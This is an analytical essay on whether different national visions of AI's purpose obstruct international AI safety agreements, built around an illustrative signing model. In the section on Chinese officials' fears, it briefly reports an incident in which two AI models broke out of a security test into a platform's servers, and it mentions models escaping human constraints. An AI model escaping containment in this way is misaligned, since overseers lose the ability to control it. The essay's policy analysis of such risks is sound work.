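# Do Different Visions of AI's Purpose Obstruct International Cooperation on AI Safety?

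## Visions of AI's purpose and how they could block an agreement

International cooperation on AI safety consists of commitments between governments to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Any such commitment is a safety agreement, whether it is a joint statement or a binding limit that inspectors check. The harms range from criminals using AI to break into hospital networks to loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Some are shared hazards, which would hurt rival states alike, whoever caused them.

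Governments differ about what AI is for. Some describe it as a route to machines far more capable than people, some as a tool for raising productivity, and some as something a nation must control to stay independent. A government's or company's vision of purpose is what it says AI is for. This vision shapes what a government hopes to gain from AI and what it fears, so governments with different visions may struggle to agree on safety.

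António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was more hopeful at the General Assembly in September 2026. He urged the governments with the strongest AI to open a dialogue like the one between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, when "strategic rivals came to recognise the need to manage shared existential risks" (*Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'*, The Express Tribune, 2026). If shared danger was enough to get those two governments to cooperate, different visions of AI's purpose should not prevent an agreement now, and the real obstacles are more likely distrust, rivalry and the difficulty of verifying that each party keeps its commitments. At the same session, President Donald Trump called international supervision of AI a "globalist scheme". He may reject it because he expects so much from AI, which would suggest that visions do matter, or because he does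 not want to concede anything to China, which would point to rivalry. Telling these motives apart requires being precise about how a vision affects a government's reasons for signing.

### Three visions

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. A government with a superintelligence vision sees AI mainly as the way to get there, and usually thinks it matters a great deal who arrives first. Trump put this idea briefly in his UN speech when he said "whoever wins super intelligence wins". *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) credits that wording to Fox News alone, because news outlets transcribed the speech differently, and adds that Trump claimed a large lead over China. Trump also predicted that the technology would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". Since September 2026, however, the White House has used "super intelligence",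 or SI, as its name for AI in general, so the phrase does not prove that Washington has machines beyond human ability in mind. The claim that whoever wins it "wins" is better evidence, because people don't talk that way about ordinary office software.

The productivity vision treats AI mainly as a tool to spread through industry and public services. The State Council, China's cabinet, set it out in August 2025 in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), which calls for "the broad and deep integration of AI across all industries". The initiative covers science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) describes the aim as faster cultivation of "new quality productive forces", Beijing's phrase for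 growth that comes from advanced technology. The targets are for adoption, with smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to pass a penetration rate of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government that measures success by adoption can succeed without building the world's most capable model.

A state with a sovereignty vision wants AI it controls, so that it doesn't depend on foreign suppliers or foreign rules. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in June 2026 that "we cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies that keep hospitals running and energy grids stable (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). The Commission's package contains two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, as well as a strategy for open-source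 software and a roadmap for AI in energy. The Commission's reasoning was that Europe still relies heavily on outside suppliers for its core digital technologies while its need for computing power is growing.

These visions are simplified types, and real governments combine them. In its plan for spreading AI, the State Council also asks for "security and controllability", and the Commission wants wider choice for European businesses as well as autonomy. How well these official statements match what governments fund and build is a separate question.

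### From joint statements to binding limits

"An AI safety agreement" can mean very different things, and a vision of AI's purpose that would block one kind of agreement may be harmless to another. These agreements can be arranged in four levels.

A joint statement is the least demanding kind of agreement. Governments sign a common text on which dangers matter and what they intend to do about them. They give up some freedom in what they can say but little else, and there is nothing to inspect.

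An incident channel is a direct line through which governments alert each other to serious AI accidents or misuse. If an AI agent escaped from a test in one country and began to attack computers in another, officials could explain within minutes that the attack was an accident. The channel doesn't slow anyone's research, though governments that use it must accept some embarrassment and disclose a few facts. A government that cheats can at worst stay silent or lie, which leaves the others roughly as well informed as they were without the channel.

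Under a shared testing practice, governments agree to test new AI models for the same dangers by the same methods, and perhaps to exchange results. This is riskier because it can reveal sensitive information. For example, a partner can learn something about how to break into a power grid from a good test of whether a model can do it, and the results show how advanced each side's models are.

The agreement at the top is a binding limit, such as a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a single model. It is the only one that requires a state to give up AI it could otherwise have had. It also gives states the most to gain from cheating, because a state that trains in secret while its rival holds back could end up well ahead.

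### When a state signs

A simple condition shows where a vision of purpose makes a difference on this ladder. It is an illustration rather than an established model, and all its numbers are invented. A state signs an agreement when

(fall in the probability of disaster it expects) × (loss if disaster comes) > B + R + C

The left side is the safety gain the state expects, which is how much it thinks the agreement would reduce the chance of disaster, multiplied by the harm a disaster would do. If it thinks the agreement would cut that chance from 10% to 8%, and a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, the expected gain is 0.02 × 1,000, or 20.

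The terms on the right side count against an agreement. B is the AI benefit forgone: the growth, medicine, military strength or independence that the state would have had without the agreement. R is the rival's relative gain, or how much the agreement improves the rival's position relative to the state's. If a limit stops the leader and lets the runner-up catch up, the leader's R is high even when both forgo the same benefit. C is the exposure to cheating, or the harm a state expects to suffer if it complies and the other side secretly does not. Better verification lowers C.

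A state's vision of AI's purpose affects how much danger it sees, and so how much it expects an agreement to reduce risk. It also affects B. Rivalry affects R and C. The loss from disaster stays at 1,000 for every state in the example because the hazard is shared.

In a hypothetical negotiation, one state seeks superintelligence and the other mainly wants productivity. They consider first a channel for communicating about AI incidents and then a limit on AI training.

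| Agreement | State | Expected gain | Costs | Signs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Superintelligence-seeking | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Incident channel | Productivity-minded | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Training limit | Superintelligence-seeking | 20 | 80 (B 50, R 20, C 10) | No |
| The same, with perfect verification | Superintelligence-seeking | 20 | 70 (B 50, R 20, C 0) | No |
| The same, after a serious fright | Superintelligence-seeking | 100 | 80 (B 50, R 20, C 10) | Yes |
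| Training limit | Productivity-minded | 2 | 4 (B 1, R 0, C 3) | No |
| The same, with better verification | Productivity-minded | 2 | 1.5 (B 1, R 0, C 0.5) | Yes |

The incident channel suits both sides. One side considers it more than twice as useful as the other does, but this doesn't matter because the channel requires so little of them. The case for shared danger therefore looks strong for the less demanding forms of cooperation.

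The training limit fails with both states, for opposite reasons. The superintelligence-seeking state sees real danger in AI and expects ten times as much safety benefit from a limit as the other state does, but it still refuses because the limit would take away what it most wants. Even if inspectors could verify compliance perfectly and the state did not care about its rival's position, it would be giving up 50 to gain 20. It signs only if it comes to believe that the limit would cut the chance of disaster by ten percentage points instead of two, perhaps after an accident or an alarming test result. The gain is then 100, against total losses of 80.

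The productivity-minded state would lose little from the limit, because it can spend years putting existing models into factories and clinics. But it doesn't see much danger from AI either, so even a modest worry about cheating is enough to keep it from signing. That worry accounts for three quarters of its costs, and the state would sign if C fell from 3 to 0.5. It would also sign without any new inspectors if greater alarm about AI raised its gain to 5.

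An agreement needs both states to sign, and in this example both their visions of AI and their distrust stand in the way. Better verification alone would persuade the productivity-minded state to sign, but not the superintelligence-seeking one. Alarming only the superintelligence-seeking state would persuade it to sign, but the productivity-minded state would still refuse. Alarm in both states could secure both signatures, but it would have to be severe. A scare that raises the expected gain by 3 would be enough for the productivity-minded state but would leave the other state's expected gain at 23, far below its costs of 80.

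The superintelligence vision can both hinder and help cooperation. It makes governments less willing to accept a limit because the prize is so large. It can also increase the fear that motivates a limit, since a government that truly expects machines far more capable than people has good reason to ask whether people could still control them. Which effect is stronger depends on how likely the government thinks control is to fail. Trump's UN speech described a very large prize and showed very little fear. The Express Tribune reported that he repeated his claim there that warnings about AI were a hoax. In the terms of the example, B is high and almost nothing offsets it. A government that expected the same prize but took the warnings seriously could be the most willing of all to sign an agreement.

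States with a sovereignty vision fit the condition less neatly because they stand to lose independence. A training limit that froze today's ranking would leave them permanently reliant on whoever was ahead when it took effect, and a testing scheme run from abroad would subject them to the foreign rules they hoped to escape. Both measures belong in B. But dependence also gives these states a reason to want an incident channel, perhaps a better reason than the producers have, because a country whose hospitals run on another country's AI would want to be told when something goes wrong.

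The condition has two weaknesses that affect the whole dispute. First, it assumes that a state's own signature decides whether there is an agreement. This is roughly true between two great powers but false among 193 UN members, where a small country might benefit from the safety without signing anything. Second, it separates vision from rivalry too cleanly. If whoever wins the race to superintelligence wins everything, each gain by a rival brings the state closer to total defeat, so R rises along with B. American policy already combines vision and rivalry. Trump's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), justifies US leadership in AI partly by the "dominance across many domains" it would bring.

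If visions of AI's purpose obstruct agreement, they therefore do so mostly through their content, and only sometimes through the differences between them. Two governments that both seek superintelligence, and both think the winner takes all, agree about what AI is for. But each would face a B of 50 and a large R, so they would find it harder to agree on a training limit than two governments that both wanted better factories.

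### Bundling, forums and words

Visions could also obstruct an agreement less directly, because they help determine what else governments demand in exchange for cooperating on safety, a practice known as bundling. A state focused on productivity wants chips and open models, one focused on sovereignty wants its own computing power, and one that thinks it is winning a race to superintelligence wants to protect its lead. The talks between the United States and China already involve such demands. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Washington research institute Brookings, lists open-source models, Chinese access to American models and US export controls on AI chips among the issues that the two sides must settle to put their dialogue on the right path. Ahead of the meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping scheduled for September 24, 2026, Asia Times (2026)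 expected intellectual property and the risks of the most advanced models to top the agenda.

In the invented numbers, the productivity-minded state gains 2 from an incident channel that places a burden of 1 on it. If the agreement also requires a concession on intellectual property with a burden of 2, the state rejects an agreement it wanted. The superintelligence-seeking state, with a gain of 5, would still accept. Agreements that demand little are easy to sign, but added demands can easily spoil them because the net gain is so small.

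Bundling can also make an agreement possible. If the training limit came with access to chips worth 3 to the productivity-minded state, that state would sign even without better verification. But a bundled offer invites suspicion about its purpose. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations that July. They expected tighter American controls in any case. People who see an offer of safety talks as a move in the race will assign high values to R and C whatever the agreement's terms.

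Different visions of AI's purpose can also lead governments to prefer different forums. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes about six weeks in which the G7, a club of rich democracies, seated the heads of leading AI companies with its leaders at Évian in France, the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and China prepared its own World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Including company heads suits a government that cares about the most advanced models, while giving every state a seat suits governments that worry about living under other people's rules. A government may refuse to join a forum because of what its attendance would concede, and the safety proposals made there are then never considered on their merits.

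When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings. The difference may reflect competing visions of AI, with one side treating it as an engineering hazard and the other as a question of relations between powers, but poor preparation could equally explain it.

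The Chinese term 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety", protection from accidents, and "security", protection from deliberate harm. Translators at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, choose between the two English words case by case. Chinese readers may therefore take a promise of "AI safety" in an English text to cover sabotage and hostile states as well. This ambiguity can make it easier for two delegations to sign an agreement, but it can also lead to disputes later about what the agreement means.

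The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on September 29 that Trump had signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms wherever the rule applies, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026). The stated reason is that today's systems "increasingly amplify human ingenuity", which is consistent with a vision of AI purely as a means to productivity. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that the new term for now covers exactly the systems that meet the existing legal definition of AI, so both terms are in use for the same systems. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress.

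Suppose a draft treaty proposed a ban on building superintelligence until scientists could show how to control it. Its drafters would mean machines far beyond human ability, but under the order's working definition, an American agency could read it as a ban on all AI. A definitions clause would easily fix this, so differences in vocabulary are the least serious of the ways different visions of AI could block an agreement, unless a government is looking for a reason to refuse.

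## How far American, Chinese and other national aims for AI differ

The hypothetical negotiation between a state seeking superintelligence and one seeking productivity fits the United States and China fairly well, but it overstates their differences. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) contrasts the American view that the first nation to reach true superintelligence wins everything with Chinese officials' aim of having AI in use at every level of an economy they can monitor and steer. However, the two governments' main policy documents are more alike than this contrast suggests, and some Chinese companies now talk about AI much as American companies do.

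### Two national plans

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The White House expected the rewards to go to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem, meaning the chips, models and applications that others build on. The plan never sets superintelligence as a goal. Nor does it seem to have been a priority two months later, when The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) judged the Trump administration fairly sceptical of both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), and keener to protect the worldwide lead of American technology. AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, a step short of superintelligence. A year later, Trump said that whoever wins super intelligence wins.

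The White House wanted the most powerful AI systems in the world, but it said the bottleneck was "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations, and named health care as a slow sector. It proposed creating places where companies could try AI tools quickly, measuring how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks, and regularly comparing how far American and rival security agencies have adopted AI. On the official web page for *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration adds that growth and jobs ultimately come from the uses of technology, an argument a Chinese planner could also make.

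The main purpose of the AI Plus initiative, which China's State Council issued a month after the American plan, is AI adoption. The State Council set targets for 2027 and 2030, and wants China to have "fully entered" a new intelligent economy and smart society by 2035. It put the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, in charge of coordination. A later policy for factories, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, adds a target of 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

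China's 2030 goal is a 90% adoption rate for AI agents and "new generation" smart devices, which the State Council says include AI-powered phones, computers, cars and wearables. VandeHei overstates the goal by describing it as integrating AI across 90% of the economy, but fairly remarks that America has nothing like it. The State Council does not explain how officials should measure the rate. Consumers replacing their phones could bring China much closer to the target even if factories changed little.

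In AI Plus, the State Council asks not only for adoption but also for basic research on model architectures, breakthroughs in AI chips, and very large computing clusters. A country that wanted the most capable models would also need these.

| | America's AI Action Plan (July 2025) | AI Plus (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Global dominance in AI | Deep integration of AI across economy and society |
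| Adoption target | None comparable | Above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for smart devices and agents |
| Who leads | Private companies, with government removing obstacles | Economic planners, with regions and ministries carrying it out |
| Severe risks named | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | None in the paragraph on security, which covers opaque models, false answers and bias |
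| Policy abroad | Export the full range of American AI to allies; deny chips to adversaries | Open-source technology, capacity building, the UN as main channel |

By the summer of 2025, the White House had written more about catastrophic misuse of AI than China's State Council had, even though the United States was supposedly racing ahead while China was content with productivity gains. The White House warned that the most powerful systems might soon help people mount cyberattacks or make weapons of mass destruction, and told its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test them together with their developers. It wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers. According to CSET, it also sought research into interpreting and controlling AI, because unpredictable systems are hard to use in high-stakes national security work. The State Council asked for monitoring, early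 warning and emergency response, but the faults it named are those of ordinary software products. The White House's interest in risk was largely national, however. It valued tests of American models partly as a preview of what adversaries would soon possess, which gave it little reason to share them.

The American and Chinese governments describe their AI exports differently, but both want other countries to build on their technology. The White House offers hardware, models and standards to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance", and worries that countries it doesn't supply will turn to rivals. The State Council calls AI an international public good and promises to help poorer countries build their own capabilities. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a Chinese action plan of July 2026 that takes AI Plus abroad through shared open-source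 communities and better access to computing power. The two governments are competing for the same customers, and would be even if they had identical ideas of what AI is for.

### Chinese companies that aim higher

In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told a developer conference that AGI would pave the way for artificial superintelligence, which could produce a generation of "super scientists" (*China lags behind US at AI frontier but could quickly catch up*). Executives have commercial reasons to talk like this, so a more persuasive example is DeepSeek, whose cheap models surprised American competitors in early 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that the goal remained AGI, according to the South China Morning Post. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* relays a similar account from Chinese state-owned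 media. Liang supplied about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan that the company raised, a share The Lowdown puts at 40%, which suggests that he wasn't only trying to impress investors.

Other companies are working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, describes Chinese developers trying to close the gap with American ones in this area. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, a Beijing laboratory also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

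Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* gives the most careful account of this work. MiniMax, a company that its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", and the Shanghai researchers described their work in terms of AI Plus. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, since automated coding is useful whatever one believes about AGI. But analysts who judge Chinese ambitions by counting mentions of AGI in official texts will miss such work.

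Chinese researchers also tend to mean something different by AGI than Americans do. Many expect human-level intelligence to require a robot body, so that the system can learn by acting in the physical world and observing the results. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, likewise found China's top state-funded institutes exploring routes to AGI that involve embodiment. Qian points out that this theory suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips, just as a theory of rapid software-driven progress suits one with abundant chips. The difference could matter in a negotiation, because American officials would notice that a cap on computing power would probably constrain American laboratories sooner than a Chinese programme that depends on large numbers of robots.

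### What Chinese officials fear

VandeHei said in September 2026 that Beijing doesn't worry much about rogue AI ending humanity and fears above all that AI will turn against the regime. The evidence was a public warning that month from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, about "cognitive warfare against China" and threats to political and ideological security. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reported that China had dismissed Silicon Valley's alarm as "fearmongering", and argued that Beijing's more immediate fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart.

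Chinese officials and Party publications had already gone further than that. In January the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran a dialogue titled *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is watching superintelligence") (Peng and Zeng, 2026). In July Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control at all times, as quoted in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speeding up a safe and controllable system of AI development") (Zhang, 2026). A week after Xi's speech, the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI slips out of control?") (Zhong, 2026), which discussed an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The article cited the incident as proof that America's market-led approach pays too little attention to safety, but it also took the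 danger seriously, noting a growing view that loss of control is a real risk.

On November 16, *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") (Qing, 2026), which says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers thought the article might reflect the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

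The passage is easy to overread, since it is one sentence in a long article that gives far more space to deepfakes, military AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, and American export controls. Qing does not propose slowing development. Eleven days later, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a just and reasonable system of global AI governance together") recommended starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A government that truly feared for human survival would presumably want to discuss that early. Still, at least in print, the Party's journal now takes loss of control more seriously than Trump did in September. Trump's tone had also changed by November, judging by his remark about superintelligence, "It may be too super," which jacquesthibs used as a title.

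### The dispute over whether China is racing

American arguments against slowing down AI often rest on the claim that China won't slow down. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) sets out the reasoning: America must slow down before it loses control of AI, but it can't unless China does too, and China won't, so America can't. Whether China would refuse depends heavily on whether it is racing to superintelligence.

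Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told Congress that Chinese policymakers do not aim at AGI and want AI as a general-purpose technology for manufacturing, medicine and public services (Chan, 2026). Planned spending is consistent with his account. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion between them in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned a little over $53 billion across three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and robotics, and treats Liang and Wu, who talk about AGI, as exceptions.

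Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, one of the experts Thompson interviewed, thinks Chinese companies are more committed to AGI and self-improvement than most people believe, though he admits his view is an outlier. He says these companies see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to American laboratories and then adopt the solutions. Some Chinese academics also see the stakes of the AI race as very high. Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’*, reports one who thinks China must not lose and warns that defeat could even weaken its position over Taiwan. Official language has also changed. China's five-year plan of March 2026 directs researchers to "explore pathways toward the development of" AGI, and Qian observes that it lists AGI separately from general-purpose models, which rules out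 the older, more innocuous translation of the Chinese term.

The spending figures fit both accounts. A country may spend little on computing power because it does not want superintelligence, or because it wants it very much but cannot buy the chips. Chan acknowledges that American export controls and scarce capital both hold Chinese companies back. VandeHei puts China's best models about half a year behind America's, while Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months. The small gap does not settle the question either, because a country can stay close behind for commercial reasons alone.

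What Beijing does when it has a choice is a better test of its aims. Chan notes that after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government convinced that the first to reach superintelligence wins everything would have bought every chip it could. China's great national effort is in semiconductors, and Chan compares that programme to the Manhattan Project. Domestic producers had 41% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. These policies suggest that China is pursuing technological sovereignty more than trying to reach superintelligence first. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a government that expected the race to last twenty years rather than two might also put its own chips first.

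As of late 2026, the most defensible position is close to Qian's, that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". Several leading companies are pursuing AGI, some scientists have influence with the leadership, and the state encourages exploration, but there is no sign of a centrally directed crash programme. The confident claim that China isn't interested in AGI has become hard to defend. It has also become hard to defend the claim that China would obviously refuse any limit on AGI, since the government has not yet committed itself to building it.

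### Sovereign AI in India, the Emirates and Europe

States with a sovereignty vision differ in what they are willing to depend on other countries for. India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about 10,372 crore rupees, then roughly $1.25 billion. The mission funds Indian-language models from domestic companies and subsidises computing, with some 38,000 AI chips available by late 2025. India controls who uses the chips and at what price, but it still depends on foreign supply because most of them are American designs. In its November 2025 guidelines, the government favoured existing laws over a new AI act but proposed a national database of AI incidents. Incident reports from other countries would clearly be useful for such a database too.

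The United Arab Emirates develops its own Falcon models, but its largest AI project, a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi announced with the United States in May 2025, depends on American chips. When the United States approved a large chip sale to the Emirati company G42 that November, it attached security and reporting conditions. The Emirates accepted foreign scrutiny of some of its most valuable computers in order to get the chips. A safety agreement might be able to use the same bargain, offering chips in exchange for oversight to other states that depend on foreign suppliers.

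The European Union supports oversight of AI as long as its own institutions carry it out. Its AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations pose systemic risk, and requires their developers, wherever they are based, to test them and report serious incidents to the Commission. The EU also wants European chips and cloud computing, which it is pursuing through a package for technological sovereignty. Regulation and sovereignty can conflict, as they did in France. In November 2023, while European institutions were still negotiating the act, France joined Germany and Italy in asking for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the underlying models. France had an interest in protecting Mistral, a national champion founded in Paris that year. A government that wants technological sovereignty has more reason to regulate AI when the suppliers are foreign than when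 one of them is domestic.

### Disagreements inside each country

Some of the widest differences are within countries. According to Sheehan in Thompson's interviews, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that losing AI to China would mean "it's all over", because a Chinese superintelligence could disable America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan adds that nuclear security specialists find this very hard to accept. American laboratories are the main force behind the pursuit of superintelligence, yet in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed to "pace the frontier" and won support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The Straits Times' columnist called the phrase hollow. Even so, for a few weeks these executives sounded more worried about AI than the US president did.

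In China the planning agency wants adoption, the security ministry wants political stability and several laboratories want AGI. The same funding can serve more than one of these aims, and Qian describes state-backed laboratories interpreting AI Plus creatively to justify research on AGI. The aims can also conflict. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that in July 2026 DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending a second round of fundraising, days after remarks attributed to Liang on US–Chinese competition went viral. The timing suggests that such ambitions may be awkward for a Chinese company to discuss publicly, though it proves little on its own.

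These divisions affect what a delegation can offer. A Chinese team led by the planning agency would have little to lose from a limit on training, but one that listened to DeepSeek would have more to lose. An American team led by the Treasury might refuse a limit that specialists elsewhere in the government considered harmless.

### Differences that bear on an agreement

The difference that matters most for a binding limit is how firmly each government believes that whoever reaches superintelligence first wins for good. Senior Americans say this, but Beijing has not acted as if it agreed. Asia Society disputes the belief, arguing that rivals would copy any breakthrough, as the Soviet Union did when it ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years. As long as Washington holds the belief, it will put both B and R very high.

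China's B is smaller, but the invented figure of 1 for a state focused on productivity now looks too low, because companies like DeepSeek have something to lose. If B were 2, that state would refuse the training limit even with better verification. Greater fear could offset the higher B, so it matters whether *Qiushi*'s warning reflects the leadership's thinking.

The American and Chinese governments would have to agree on which dangers an incident channel covers. Both worry about attacks on infrastructure. Qing writes of criminals using AI to break into water and power systems in several cities in 2026, and the White House wanted an information-sharing centre for much the same threat within the United States. They disagree about speech. Chen counts hostile influence on public opinion as a security threat, whereas the White House wants its experts to examine Chinese models for censorship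 and Communist Party talking points. A channel would avoid this dispute if it covered only cyberattacks and escaped agents, but would probably fail if it covered "harmful information".

The United States and China take similar positions on outside supervision of AI, though for different reasons. The White House objects to international bodies that promote "burdensome regulations", while the Chinese Communist Party journal *Qiushi* defends each state's right to choose its own model of governance and opposes any single template. A binding limit on AI would require foreign inspectors in each country's laboratories, and neither position leaves much room for them.

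## The argument that shared danger is enough for agreement

Governments that refuse foreign inspectors and disagree about what AI is for may still want to prevent the same accidents. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety, made this point in 2025 while promoting a call for international limits on AI. As The Verge Today reported, he told journalists that nations which can't yet agree on what they want to do with AI must at least agree on what it must never do. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

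1. Some AI hazards cross borders, whoever causes them.
2. Both sides recognise those hazards.
3. Some measures against them don't require either side to give up its vision of AI's purpose.
4. Each side can see well enough whether the other complies.

If all four premises hold, rivals don't need a common purpose to reach a safety agreement. In the signing condition, the first two premises provide the expected safety gain, the third keeps B (the AI benefit forgone) small, and the fourth keeps C (the exposure to cheating) small. No premise covers R, the rival's relative gain, so a state could accept all four and still refuse to sign because the measure would help its rival more. American sceptics of talks with China hold roughly this view.

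The premises also don't show that shared danger is enough for agreement. They show that a common purpose is unnecessary, but governments with strong reasons to agree can still fail to do so, for instance because of a trade dispute.

### Agreeing without a common reason

The idea comes from law and political philosophy. In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people who disagree about fundamentals agree on what to do in a particular case. For example, judges with rival theories of free speech can rule for a speaker on narrow grounds they all accept, without settling which theory is right. The philosopher John Rawls had set out a related but more demanding idea in 1993, the overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions or philosophies support the same basic rules, each for their own moral reasons.

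In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) applied both ideas to AI, drawing on a workshop with scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese universities. They thought that most people underestimate how much misunderstanding undermines trust between East Asia and the West, and overestimate how much fundamental disagreement does. For example, widely repeated American figures for China's public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten. They argued that governments can agree on practical rules even where values differ. Their best example, borrowed from the philosopher Charles Taylor, is human rights, which Western thinkers and Buddhists justify in very different ways. Another of their examples, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, weakens their case because no nuclear-armed state has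 joined it.

Pak-Hang Wong objected in 2009 that norms which everyone can accept for different reasons may be too thin to mean anything, and Johnny Søraker had earlier acknowledged that they might be fragile. "AI must stay under human control" is thin in this way, since the United States and China could both sign it without settling which humans or what kind of control. Many participants in the research for *Lost in Translation* (2026) made a similar complaint, that popular AI ethics frameworks assume particular ideas of harm and fairness and so apply poorly elsewhere. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a rule with several independent justifications is sturdier than a rule with one. That seems right for specific rules. A duty to warn the other government within an hour if a model copies itself onto outside servers requires something definite, whatever each government's reasons for accepting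 it.

Rawls might not have counted a US–Chinese agreement as an overlapping consensus. He contrasted that idea with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only while it suits both parties, which he illustrated with a treaty between states with conflicting aims. A truce may be enough for an incident channel, because both countries will continue to have networks that can fail. It is much weaker support for a limit on training, which either side would be most tempted to abandon when it thought it was about to win.

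ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also exclude cases in which one culture uses practical arguments to force its values on others. US Treasury Secretary Bessent came close to doing this in May 2026 when, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), he wanted to put American best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". Chinese officials could accept a duty to report accidents far more easily than a plan to spread American values.

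### Which dangers cross borders

The evidence for the first premise is strong, at least for misuse. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, notes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that people anywhere can misuse a model, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 have found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. It puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a dangerous ability that appears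 in one company's product may be available to criminals everywhere within a year.

Rivalry itself creates another shared hazard, which is that one country could mistake an AI accident for an attack by the other. American and Chinese security experts have warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, one government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)). Deeper distrust makes such an accident more dangerous, so for this hazard at least, rivalry is a reason to cooperate.

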